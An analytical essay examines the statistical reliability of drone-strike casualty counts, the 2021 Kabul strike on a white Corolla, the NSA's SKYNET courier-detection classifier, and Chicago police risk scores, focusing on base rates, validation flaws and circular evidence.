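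It is often reasonable to guess that a man killed near militants was one himself, because militants do spend time with other militants. But an agency that records every such man as a militant can't use its records to measure how often the guess was right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 strikes kill 600 fighters, 300 innocent men, and 100 women and children. The true share of innocent people is 40%, but officials record only the women and children as civilians, or 10% of the dead. Now suppose analysts become careless, and the next 100 strikes kill 300 fighters, 600 innocent men, and 100 women and children. The true share rises to 70%, but the recorded share is still 10%.

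At Radaa, all 12 of the named dead were men between 20 and 65, so this rule would count none of them as civilians unless someone later proved otherwise. The rule can also distort later decisions if analysts use the dead as labelled examples of militants, because the wedding guests would then count as evidence that armed men in convoys are militants.

One reader of Heller's post objected that counting the dead after an attack is different from choosing whom to attack. That is correct, but a bad count still prevents the government from finding out how good its choices were. Another reader warned against treating anonymous officials' remarks to a newspaper as government policy. Heller replied that critics could take the officials at their word until the government explained its real position.

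The US government's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities*, published in July 2016 by ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, denies that all military-age men near a target count as combatants. It adds that its range for non-combatant deaths includes people for whom there was not enough evidence to call them combatants, which is the opposite of the reported rule. This would remove the problem if reviewers applied it strictly, but ODNI did not publish its findings on individual strikes, so outsiders cannot check whether they did.

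### Official and independent counts

The ODNI figures cover 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between January 2009 and the end of 2015. According to Long War Journal's *US government releases data on ‘counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities’* (2016), the unnamed countries probably included Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya.

The other counts in this table come from Pakistan. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London-based group, compiled one from media reports and witness testimony. It also published an internal Pakistani document, which it described in *Leaked Pakistani Report Confirms High Civilian Death Toll* (2013). The Associated Press interviewed about 80 villagers at the sites of ten of the deadliest attacks in an 18-month period.

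| Source | Coverage | People killed | Civilians or non-combatants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI | 473 strikes, 2009–2015 | 2,436–2,697 | 64–116 | 2–5% |
| Leaked Pakistani document | 75 strikes | 746 | at least 147 | at least 20% |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | Pakistan, to early 2012 | 2,383–3,109 | 464–815 | about 20–30% |
| Associated Press | 10 strikes | at least 194 | 56, including tribal police | 29% |

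These counts cover different places and years, so they should not agree exactly. But ODNI acknowledges that non-governmental estimates for the same period and kind of strike ranged from more than 200 to slightly more than 900 non-combatant deaths. The lowest estimate is nearly double ODNI's own upper figure.

ODNI says it has intelligence that outsiders lack, for example about whether a dead man gave orders or carried out military tasks for an armed group. It also says that militants spread false information in local media. Both points are plausible, but the leaked Pakistani document lists about 94 children, who alone would be 13% of the dead, and secret intelligence is unlikely to show that many of them belonged to armed groups.

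The independent counts may be wrong in either direction. The Columbia Human Rights Clinic examined the tracking organisations' data on Pakistan in 2011 and found that the data necessarily reproduced the flaws of the news stories used to compile it. Many of those stories came from anonymous Pakistani intelligence agents, who, according to the Associated Press, often did not distinguish between militants and civilians.

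American officials told the Associated Press that they had no reliable evidence of civilian deaths in any of the ten attacks, including the one at Datta Khel. If ODNI still counted none there in 2016, adding the 38 civilians and police that villagers reported killed would raise its lower figure from 64 to 102.

The Associated Press investigation is also the best public evidence in favour of the strikes. Villagers said that at least 138 of the 194 dead were militants. Excluding Datta Khel, the figure was 134 of 152, or 88%. Their account contradicted the militants' claims that drones mostly killed civilians, and they said that no civilian had died in six of the ten attacks.

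If one man in ten in the area were a fighter (an invented figure), the selection of men would need a likelihood ratio of about 67 to reach that 88%. The real selection was therefore probably far better than attacking men at random. We cannot infer from this how well signatures in particular worked, because the ten attacks may have included strikes on named people, and the reporters had picked some of the deadliest attacks rather than a representative sample.

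The errors were also very uneven. Datta Khel accounts for 38 of the 56 dead who were not militants, because one mistaken judgement about a gathering applied to everyone in it. An operator can't use an average precision of 71% or 88% to judge how likely the next large group is to be a village assembly.

The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) cites a leaked document about an operation in Afghanistan in which nearly nine out of ten people killed by airstrikes over five months were not the intended targets. This suggests that operators knew much less about most of the people they killed than about the people they targeted. The figure does not measure civilian deaths, since some of the unintended victims may have been fighters.

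Obama also signed an executive order on civilian casualties in 2016. According to Small Wars Journal, it directed agencies to consider credible reports from non-governmental organisations when they reviewed strikes, and required yearly public figures. The next official figures were closer to the independent count. Purkiss (2017), writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, reports that the government counted 53 strikes and one non-combatant death in 2016, while the Bureau counted 49 strikes and four to six civilian deaths. Even accurate death counts would not show whether the strikes prevented attacks, and *Analyzing the Legality and Effectiveness of US Targeted Killing* (2023) observes that the legal debate has hardly examined the strikes' effectiveness.

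### The white Corolla in Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a drone strike killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans in a suicide bombing at the airport. The American military expected another attack.

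General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of American forces in the region, described the day in a press briefing (transcript in CENTCOM, *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command*, 2021). Intelligence reports had repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. Analysts also had reports that ISIS-K was using a particular house, so they sent as many as six drones to watch it.

| Time | What the observers saw | How they interpreted it |
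|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | A white Corolla stops at the house and its occupants receive a bag | The car from the warnings |
| 11:19 | Men unload bags and jugs at an office | A report at about this time said an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies |
| 2:00 to 3:47 | The car returns to the office and men load items into the boot | Explosives |
| 4:51 | The car backs into a courtyard 3 km from the airport and a man approaches | An accomplice, and a car that could reach the airport very quickly |
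| 4:53 | The missile causes a large fireball | Explosives in the car |

The office belonged to an aid organisation, Nutrition and Education International. For most of the day the car had carried men and their bags between homes and offices, as it would if the driver were giving colleagues a lift. A propane tank most likely caused the fireball.

The identification depended mostly on the first match. The Intercept reported that the Corolla was considered the most common vehicle on Afghan roads. If one car in ten were a white Corolla and ten cars stopped at the house that day (both figures are invented), there would be a 65% chance that at least one was a white Corolla, even if ISIS-K had never planned to use one. The military also had more than 60 threat reports, some conflicting, to compare with the car's movements, so an innocent driver was likely to match something in them.

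Once the analysts had chosen the car, that choice shaped how they interpreted everything that followed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports that the bag caught their attention because the airport bomber had used a computer bag. But innocent people routinely carry computer bags, pick up passengers and visit offices. Each of these acts has a likelihood ratio near 1, so eight hours of them should have left the probability that the driver was hostile almost where it was after the first stop.

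An investigation by the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reached a similar conclusion. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page summary, blames execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication. It finds that the car posed no risk to American forces and that no law was violated. Said told reporters that the intelligence itself had probably not failed, and that the mistake was connecting it to that house and car. The team never tracked the Corolla that Said believed it should have followed. The video also contained evidence of a child in the courtyard two minutes before the strike.

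Under the counting rule reported in 2012, the three dead men would have been counted as combatants. That account became hard to sustain because the strike also killed seven children, and because reporters could reach the house and talk to the family. Until then, senior officers had continued to defend the attack.

Said called the Kabul strike unique because of the danger and the lack of time, and McKenzie said that future operations would allow longer observation of a target's habits. Time pressure probably contributed, but drones had been present on both days of the Datta Khel meeting, and analysts had watched the hostages' compound for hundreds of hours. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that the strike raises doubts about the methods of the whole programme. Longer observation helps only if analysts look for evidence that would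 distinguish an attacker from an aid worker.

According to CBS News, one of the investigation's recommendations was a "red team" to argue against the prevailing interpretation during an operation. In Kabul, such a team could have asked how many other white Corollas had stopped at suspect houses that week, and what an ordinary driver would have done differently.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from these four strikes, because they became known for unusual reasons. They hit a meeting the Pakistani army knew about, a wedding, two foreign hostages, and a family in a city full of journalists. Zenko told The Intercept that there had probably been 350 to 400 strikes of this kind in Pakistan alone for which the public has no documentary evidence.

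## The NSA's SKYNET test: finding couriers by phone behaviour

In June 2012, while drone strikes on unidentified people continued in Pakistan, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) described a programme called SKYNET, which tried to find al-Qaeda's couriers from their phone use. Couriers mattered because the group's leaders sent messages by hand, and a year earlier the CIA had found Osama bin Laden by tracking one.

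The main evidence is the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of slides that Edward Snowden leaked. The analysts asked whether "a handful of courier selectors" could help them find others that "behave similarly". A selector is an identifier, such as a phone number or SIM card, that stands for a person in intelligence records. They searched about 55 million selectors that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They used only metadata, the records of when, where and with whom a phone communicates.

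AT&T recognised returning customers because they kept calling the same people. The NSA analysts were looking for different people with similar habits, and they deliberately didn't follow calls from known suspects. This is harder because two couriers may have no contacts in common, and many people who aren't couriers may have a courier's habits.

### Travel, silence and swapped SIM cards

The analysts measured 80 features of each selector's behaviour. They found, for example, that the known couriers connected to more cell towers than typical Pakistani users, which means that they travelled more. The slides don't list all 80. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a second leaked NSA presentation, covers the wider programme and names many of the behaviours that interested the agency:

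| Kind of behaviour | Examples |
|---|---|
| Travel | Trips from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back, overnight trips, visits to airports, travel on particular days of the week |
| Phone use | Low use, incoming calls only, frequently switching the phone off |
| Equipment | Excessive swapping of SIM cards or handsets |
| Other people | Travelling companions, shared contacts, being one or two steps from a suspect |

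SKYNET treated SIM-card swapping as a sign of suspicion, but listed it separately from the courier detector, so it may not have been among the 80 features in the courier test.

Some of the travel patterns came from intelligence, such as a courier's weekly route that one slide sketches "as described by the targets". This gave the NSA a better starting point than looking for unusual behaviour. But the cities on the route have millions of inhabitants, and traders, students and lorry drivers travel between them too. The phone habits also have ordinary explanations. A report on travellers between Peshawar and Lahore in November 2011 marks one entry for low use and for only sending texts and making zero-duration calls. People who are short of money often ring and hang up so that the other person will call back and pay.

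### Seven couriers and two detectors

The analysts had seven labelled examples, each consisting of a phone number and the SIM card it was used with. These may have belonged to fewer than seven people, since a courier who changed SIM cards could account for more than one pair. To test a detector, the analysts removed each pair in turn, trained the detector on the other six, and checked how high the removed pair scored. For comparison they used 100,000 random Pakistani selectors (phone identifiers), which they assumed were all innocent.

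The analysts' first detector averaged the features of the known couriers and scored every other phone by how close it came to that average. Earlier experiments had looked promising, with an error rate of 10% to 20% at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common. The detector did much worse when the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan and did not belong to the United States or its closest intelligence allies. To catch half of the couriers, it had to flag 20% of those phones. When it used only features of outgoing activity, it had to flag 43%, barely better than the 50% expected from chance.

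The second detector was a random forest, made up of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts phones by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone used more than 50 towers in a month and whether it made less than one call a day. The computer picks the questions that best separate known couriers' phones from others. A single tree tends to fit accidental details of its examples, so each tree in the forest is built from a random part of the data, using a random selection of features for each question. A phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's. The forest can detect informative combinations of habits, such as travelling a lot and hardly ever calling anyone, even if each habit is common by itself.

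The forest did far better than the average, catching half of the couriers while flagging 0.18% of the random selectors. About 180 of the 100,000 random selectors therefore scored higher than the median of the seven couriers.

The analysts then searched Anchory, a collection of the agency's intelligence reports, for more examples. They took the reports that contained the code S2I11 and the word "courier", extracted the mobile numbers, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. After they added these numbers to the training data, the false-positive rate fell to 0.008%, or about eight selectors in 100,000.

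| Detector | Training examples | False-positive rate when half the couriers are missed | Already under surveillance, top 500 | Already under surveillance, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | none | 50% | 0.64 expected | 0.13 expected |
| Average, all features | known couriers | 20% | not given | not given |
| Average, outgoing features | known couriers | 43% | not given | not given |
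| Random forest, outgoing features | known couriers | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, outgoing features | known couriers and numbers from reports | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

The added numbers are weaker labelled examples than the original seven, because a report about couriers may also mention a courier's brother, landlord or customer. The analysts also kept only numbers with interesting travel patterns, so they selected their examples partly by the behaviour the detector was supposed to evaluate. The agency in the first invented region had a similar problem, because it mostly knew about hostile people who changed phones often.

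A more basic worry is that reports about al-Qaeda couriers probably mention the seven known ones. If a courier's own number had come back into the training data this way, the test would have been far too easy, because a forest usually ranks phones it has trained on very near the top. Another figure in the slides suggests this didn't happen. The average of 1 divided by each courier's rank was 1/9.9 before the analysts added the new phone numbers and 1/14 afterwards. If this average covers the seven couriers, none of them ranked first in either test, because a single first place would have raised it to at least 1/7. The new examples could still have included another phone belonging to one of the seven.

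### From error rates to numbers of people

Even small false-positive rates produce many false alarms among 55 million selectors. A rate of 0.18% gives about 99,000, and 0.008% gives about 4,400. Calculating precision also requires the number of real couriers, which nobody outside the agency knows and the agency probably didn't know either. Suppose there were 1,000, each with one selector. A detector that misses half of them would correctly flag 500, so its precision would be 0.5% at the higher false-positive rate and about 10% at the lower one.

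| Assumed number of couriers | Precision at 0.18% false positives | Precision at 0.008% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 53% |

Only a few people can have carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders, so the first two rows seem more realistic than the last.

The better detector has a likelihood ratio of 50% divided by 0.008%, or 6,250. If that figure is right, it is well above what AT&T needed to recognise returning customers. The precision is still only about 10% because couriers are rare, about one selector in 55,000 if there were 1,000 of them.

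*Forecasting in the Light of Big Data* (2017) contrasts SKYNET with a spam filter, for which a false-positive rate of 0.008% would be exceptionally good, to warn against applying the same methods to every problem. Whether a precision of 10% is acceptable depends on what happens to the people on the list. The list would be very useful to an agency deciding whose phone records to examine next, but if the agency attacked everyone on it, it would kill about nine innocent people for each courier.

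### What seven couriers can establish

The false-positive rates depend on the threshold, which the analysts set using the scores of seven couriers. If those seven were a random sample of all couriers and the threshold is the middle courier's score, the share of couriers the detector misses has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 82%. Across that range, with 1,000 couriers and 4,400 false alarms, between 4% and 16% of the people flagged would be couriers.

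The count of false alarms is also uncertain, because 0.008% of 100,000 is only eight selectors. With so few, the true rate could by chance be anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.016%, which would mean between 1,900 and 8,700 false alarms in the full population. One of the eight might also have been a real courier. If there were 1,000 couriers among the 55 million selectors, a random sample of 100,000 would contain about two, and the analysts counted everyone in the sample as innocent.

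Six training examples can also mislead a detector. If 80 independent features were unrelated to being a courier, the probability that all six couriers would fall on the same side of the population's median would be 1 in 32 for each feature, so we would expect two or three features to show this pattern by chance. The analysts guarded against this by testing the detector on a courier left out of its training data.

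The result is much too strong to be luck. If the forest had learned nothing, the chance that at least four of the seven couriers would score above 99.82% of the random selectors would be less than one in a billion. The seven phones did resemble each other, but that may be because they belonged to one network that used one route, or even because some belonged to one person. In that case the detector would have learned the network's habits and might have missed couriers who worked for other leaders in other provinces. The slides don't show how the agency found the seven, so outsiders can't tell how typical they were.

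### The phones already under surveillance

The analysts also ran the detector on all 55 million selectors and checked how many of the highest-scoring ones the agency was already monitoring. Six of the top 100 were, about 46 times the 0.13 expected by chance. Of the top 500, 21 were already under surveillance, and the analysts took this as a sign that their approach was promising.

This test improves on the first by covering the whole population instead of a sample of 100,000. Six out of 100 can't be a coincidence when chance would give 0.13. The detector ranked people who interested the agency far above the average phone user.

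But being under surveillance doesn't prove that someone is a courier. If the analysts calculated the chance figure from the same 55 million selectors, it implies that the agency was monitoring about 0.13% of them, or roughly 70,000. Nearly all of these must have belonged to people who weren't couriers. The Intercept (2015) reports that the visible part of the list of high scorers included people supposedly linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's intelligence service, and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist".

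The test is also partly circular. Suppose an analyst starts monitoring a man because he often travels between Peshawar and Lahore and rarely uses his phone. The detector then gives him a high score for the same reasons. The agreement shows that the detector can reproduce the analyst's suspicion, but it doesn't show that the suspicion was correct. Colleagues who trust the score may become more confident in the suspicion without any new evidence.

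The extra training numbers make this worse, since the agency is more likely to monitor numbers from its own intelligence reports. The forest's top 100 included one monitored selector when the known couriers were its only examples, and six when the analysts added the report numbers. The analysts don't mention removing the report numbers from the list of 55 million. If they left them in, some of those six may have been numbers on which they had trained the forest.

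The other 94 selectors in the top 100 could have been undiscovered couriers or innocent travellers. The analysts described the unmonitored selectors only as having "interesting travel patterns". The slides don't report that anyone checked a sample of them against other evidence, such as informants' reports or the content of calls.

### How a journalist came to be ranked so high

One slide shows the "highest scoring selector that traveled to Peshawar and Lahore". It probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then the Islamabad bureau chief of the television network Al Jazeera. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and of the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and notes that he works for Al Jazeera. It says only that he ranked first among people who had travelled to those two cities, though some later accounts say SKYNET ranked him as the most likely courier overall.

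Zaidan's label did not come from the detector, since he already had a number in a US government database of more than a million people suspected of links to terrorism. The Intercept concludes that the government probably had an earlier file on him, and the presentation gives no evidence for calling him a member. The analysts apparently used a man their government already suspected to show that the program worked. If his phone was among the 21 selectors in the top 500 that were under surveillance, he counted as a success in their test.

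Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. His work is an obvious explanation for his score, since he had interviewed bin Laden several times, attended the wedding of bin Laden's son in 2001 and received taped messages from him. He said that a journalist's job was to reach out to everybody, that he had published his interviews, and that US officials could have questioned him at any time (The Intercept, *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda*, 2015). Peter Bergen, an American journalist who had also interviewed bin Laden, called Zaidan first class. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) said that treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism could discourage reporting in Pakistan, where journalists routinely interview militants.

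Letters found in bin Laden's compound also suggest that al-Qaeda dealt with Zaidan as a journalist. In 2010 bin Laden worried that someone might monitor Zaidan without his knowledge or hide a tracking device in his belongings before a meeting. Bin Laden also wanted to influence a documentary that Zaidan was planning, but only indirectly. The letters can't rule out that Zaidan was secretly a member, but they fit how we would expect a leader to treat a useful outsider.

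An intelligence agency might want to watch Zaidan because someone who receives bin Laden's tapes could lead it to bin Laden, even if that person doesn't support him. Zaidan's high score was therefore reasonable as a lead, but it was almost worthless as evidence that he belonged to al-Qaeda, because reporters who cover the group travel to the same places and meet the same people as its couriers.

The NSA's test was very unlikely to detect this problem. Suppose, for illustration, that Pakistan had 50 reporters with contacts like Zaidan's. A random sample of 100,000 of the 55 million selectors would have about a 9% chance of including any of them. The false-positive rate of 0.008% is an average over the whole population, so it is a poor guide to the rate among reporters. An innocent person with a courier-like job may be thousands of times more likely to appear near the top of the list than the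 average suggests. To find out, the analysts would have had to test the detector separately on journalists, aid workers, traders and drivers.

Jordan Daily reports that Zaidan became media adviser to Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in August 2025, and that analysts saw the appointment as a possible rapprochement with the Brotherhood or at least one of its former figures. He still held the post a year later (Eyon, 2026, *Presidential media adviser visits SANA on first anniversary of the Agency’s relaunch*). The slide's claim about the Brotherhood may therefore have had some basis, despite his denial. Al-Sharaa once led al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, but he broke with al-Qaeda years before he became president, so working for him in 2025 is very weak evidence that Zaidan belonged to al-Qaeda in 2012.

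### Patrick Ball's criticism

The slides attracted much more attention in 2016, when the news site Ars Technica published an article with a headline suggesting that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. The article's main expert was Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes his argument that there are very few known terrorists to train and test a model on. Ball added that the NSA's assessment would be worthless if it had used the same records for both.

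The second criticism applies only if the analysts tested the forest on its training data. They didn't do this for the couriers, because they removed each one from the training data before testing on it. They may have done it for the phones presumed innocent. They trained the forest on 100,000 random selectors and measured false alarms on 100,000, but don't make clear whether these were different people. A forest trained to treat a particular phone as innocent will tend to give it a low score, so testing on the same phones would make the false-positive rate look too low. The NSA could easily have checked this by counting how many of the 55 million selectors scored higher than the courier with the median score.

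Ball was more measured in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people*, calling the random forest a good algorithm but the NSA's training data insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation inadequate. The wide interval around the miss rate supports his criticism, as does the lack of any separate test on people like Zaidan. Popular Science also calculated that the program would produce about 99,000 false positives, but it used the 0.18% rate rather than the improved 0.008%.

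The analysts called their results preliminary, wrote that much remained to be done, and described the number of monitored selectors near the top as "hopefully indicative" of how the detector would perform in real use.

### Did anyone die because of a score?

Critics also linked the error rates to drone strikes. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* summarises the argument that, although the US government classified most of the 2,500 to 4,000 people killed by drones since 2004 as extremists, they may have been innocent.

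The slides don't support this conclusion. They describe an experiment that produced a ranked list, and none of them mentions a strike. The dates also count against it, because the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had counted at least 2,383 deaths from drones in Pakistan by early 2012, before the analysts presented their preliminary results. Popular Science argues that if the program flagged tens of thousands of people and drones killed about 4,000 in more than a decade, the government can't have treated every match as a target.

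According to the second NSA presentation, analysts were supposed to follow up the results by looking for common routes and meeting places, identifying other phones at those places, checking for shared contacts and handsets, and then repeating the procedure with the phones they had found. A human analyst had to evaluate the travel reports and decide which to pursue first. This process generates leads, but repeating it with unconfirmed suspects carries the danger Harper described, that suspicion eventually spreads to almost everyone.

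The scores may have contributed to decisions to kill people. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and The Intercept reports that officials often identify drone targets partly by analysing metadata and tracking phones. According to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, SKYNET probably didn't select targets by itself, but was one of several sources that informed analysts and commanders. The harm it could do would depend mainly on how much weight they gave it, which the government hasn't disclosed.

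A high score can do harm even if it is only a first step. Analysts who then watch a man travel to Lahore and switch off his phone may take this as confirmation of the score, although the same habits helped to produce it. The team in Kabul misread the white Corolla's journey in a similar way.

The legal standard also affects how dangerous a weak lead can be. Heller argued that the laws of war presume people to be civilians. The US Defense Department's manual at the time, quoted by Just Security, rejected any such legal presumption and let commanders act in good faith on the information they had. A commander whose doubtful evidence included a high courier score therefore had more freedom to attack under the manual than under Heller's reading.

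Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who had survived several air attacks in Syria, sued the US government because they believed they were on its list of people it could kill. As the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* explains, they first had to show standing, meaning a sufficient injury to bring the case. In 2018 a judge dismissed Zaidan's claim. The judge accepted for the sake of argument that he was on a SKYNET list of potential terrorists, but found it mere speculation that this had put him on a list of people to kill. The judge also noted that Zaidan hadn't identified anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had attacked.

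The judge allowed Kareem's case to continue, but an appeals court dismissed it too (Klehm, 2021, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*). Zaidan could hardly have shown a link between the agency's scores and the killings, because he would have needed to compare the names of the dead with the scores, which are secret.

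## Gang lists: Chicago's risk scores and the 2025 Alien Enemies Act deportations

In 2013 Chicago's police began ranking people by their risk of involvement in a shooting. They gave outside researchers the scores, the arrest records and a year of outcomes, so the researchers could check how accurate the scores were. Nobody outside the NSA could do this for its courier scores. In 2025 US immigration officers used a points table to decide which Venezuelans belonged to the gang Tren de Aragua, and the government flew men to a prison in El Salvador before they could dispute the result. Both programmes counted a person's ties to others as evidence about that person.

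### Co-arrests with homicide victims

Chicago's ranking, the Strategic Subject List, drew on research by Papachristos and colleagues, who found that people with social connections to homicide victims were more likely to become victims themselves. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) explains how the Illinois Institute of Technology turned this finding into a model using police arrest records.

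The first version used only two numbers for each person, based on their first-degree and second-degree links to homicide victims. If police arrested Dan and Luis together and somebody later killed Luis, Dan had a first-degree link. If police also arrested Dan with Marco, who never met Luis, Marco had a second-degree link. The model counted links over the previous five years, gave recent ones more weight, and fitted a quadratic curve, so that each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before.

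For people with many links, the estimated odds of being a homicide victim within two years were thousands of times those of the general public. Saunders and colleagues suspected that such figures came more from the shape of the model's curve than from the evidence, and the developers capped the score at "500+".

Co-arrests are easy to measure because the police already record them, but frequently arrested people have more chances to collect links. Two people arrested together may also face the same dangers only because they live on the same streets, not because one influences the other. The reason for their shared risk hardly matters if the aim is to decide whom to warn first. It matters more that the model estimated the risk of being killed, and neither of its inputs showed whether a person had ever hurt anyone.

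A police operations centre reviewed the scores and could change the selection using its own intelligence. The plan was to give each district a list of the 20 people with the highest scores there, plus everyone who scored 500 or more. The list sent out on 26 March 2013 had 426 names.

District commanders received no specific instructions about what to do with the people on the list. Saunders and colleagues observed 48 presentations at police management meetings, and more than two-thirds never mentioned the list. Most districts told officers to contact the people on it, either at home or when they saw them in the street. In one of the 22 districts, the commander and a charity representative visited people to warn them that they were in danger.

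### Three of 405 homicides

Chicago had 405 homicides in the following year. Saunders and colleagues divided the victims into four groups:

| Group | People | Homicide victims | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Linked to an earlier victim, but not on the list | 17,754 | 64 | 0.36% |
| Other people with an arrest record | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |
| Residents with no record | almost 2 million | 85 | 0.004% |

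The links were informative, since linked people who were not on the list died at about 12 times the rate of other people with an arrest record. The people on the list were supposed to be the most endangered of those linked, but they died at only about twice the rate of the linked people left off it. Only three people on the list died, so even that difference could easily be chance. If the risk stayed the same, a year with one death or with eight would not have been surprising.

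Saunders and colleagues write that people on the list were 233 times more likely to die by homicide than the average resident, but that figure compares them with residents who had no arrest record. Compared with the average across all four groups, which total nearly 2.9 million people, the rate on the list was about 50 times higher. This is still a high likelihood ratio, but more than 99% of the people on the list survived the year, and 402 of the 405 homicide victims were not on it.

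Shootings are more common than homicides, so they are easier to predict. Within a year, 29 people on the list (6.8%) had been shot or arrested for a shooting, compared with about 3% of the linked people who were not on it. The developers later reported that 29% of the 400 people an improved model ranked highest became involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is a much better result, but it also depends on how the police made their arrests.

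### The comparison group

Ideally, the researchers would have tested the list's effect by putting only a random selection of the highest scorers on it, but the police were unwilling to do this. The researchers instead compared people on the list with high scorers who were left off because of the district quotas and the operations centre's changes.

Saunders and colleagues weighted each of the 17,754 linked people by how closely they resembled the people on the list in age, sex, race, arrest history, earlier police contact, links and risk score.

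| Average per person | On the list | All linked people | Linked people after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier arrests | 18.9 | 11.3 | 18.1 |
| Police contact cards | 40.8 | 12.2 | 34.5 |
| Second-degree links | 7.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| Risk score | 269 | 30 | 209 |

The weighted group was very similar to the people on the list in most respects, but it still had fewer links and lower scores, so the researchers also adjusted for both in their regressions. Few of the 17,754 linked people closely resembled those on the list, so after weighting they provided only about as much information as 273 equally weighted people would have.

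These are the results after one year. The intervals follow from the standard errors in the study.

| Outcome | Estimate for people on the list, relative to similar people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide victim | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.9 |
| Shooting victim | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.7 |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.9 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.2 to 6.7 |
| At least one contact card | 1.48 | 1.1 to 2.0 |

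People on the list got more attention from the police but no measurable protection. The study was too small to rule out a real benefit, since the interval for shooting victims includes a reduction of more than half, but there is little reason to expect one when the usual intervention was a visit from an officer with no particular message. *Individuals*, a research database run by the policing centre CEBCP, classes the evaluation as rigorous and its outcome as "no evidence of effect".

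Homicides in the city fell by about four a month when the list appeared. Saunders and colleagues repeated the calculation with false starting dates and found a similar or larger fall for every month back to October 2012, so homicides were already declining before the police had a list.

### When an arrest is both prediction and outcome

The only large difference was in arrests for shootings, and it is based on nine people from the list and five from the matched group. Even if the list had no effect, a gap this large would appear in at least one of the five outcomes compared about one time in fifteen.

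If the effect was real, the list may have provoked shootings or helped the police make arrests. Saunders and colleagues found no sign of a surge in violence among the people on the list. The police told them that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. This fits the finding that extra contact with officers explained almost none of the difference, since a detective can pick a name from a list without having met the person.

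Suppose there are 1,000 people on a list and 1,000 similar people who are not on it, and 40 people in each group shoot somebody. The police solve one in ten shootings by unlisted people, so they arrest four of those shooters. Because they check the list first, they solve one in four shootings by listed people and arrest ten. In the arrest records, listed people then appear two and a half times as likely to shoot someone, although the two groups behaved identically.

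If the next version of the score uses arrests as an input, the ten people will rise in the ranking, as will anyone the police arrested by mistake. The 36 unlisted people who got away with a shooting will look harmless. Each new version could then appear to predict better than the last, even if the police had learned nothing new about who shoots people.

In *Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime* (2016), a post on the blog mathbabe, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil criticised the police for arresting people on their lists and then citing the share of arrested people who were on the lists as proof of accuracy. The finding about homicide victims is more trustworthy than the one about arrests, because the city records a killing whether or not the victim had a score.

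The extra arrests may have been a benefit. Saunders and colleagues consider it possible that officers used the list to find people who really had shot someone, solving crimes that would otherwise have gone unpunished. Confirming this would require following the nine cases to conviction or acquittal.

### From 426 names to 400,000 scores

By the time that evaluation appeared, the police had moved on to the fifth version of the model. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes the fifth and sixth versions, which estimated the chance that a person would be the victim or offender in a shooting within 18 months. They no longer used co-arrests. Both used age at the latest arrest, arrests for violence and weapons, the trend in the person's involvement in crime, and past injuries from shootings and assaults.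 The fifth also used drug arrests and gang affiliation, which the sixth dropped.

Everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years received a score, even if the offence was minor, and by July 2018 there were 399,412 scores. People who had survived a shooting but had never been arrested received none, because the police had identification numbers only for people they had arrested. A programme meant partly to protect victims therefore left out some people with one of the strongest known risk factors.

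The inspector general found several faults that a better formula could not have repaired:

- The scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019, so they ignored new arrests and never fell for people who stayed out of trouble.
- An arrest counted even if prosecutors dropped the case or a court acquitted the person.
- Any officer could look up a score, and from March 2015 officers sometimes wrote scores into arrest reports, which other agencies could read.
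- A person whom the police had formally warned because of a score could face harsher charges after a later arrest, even without any conviction.

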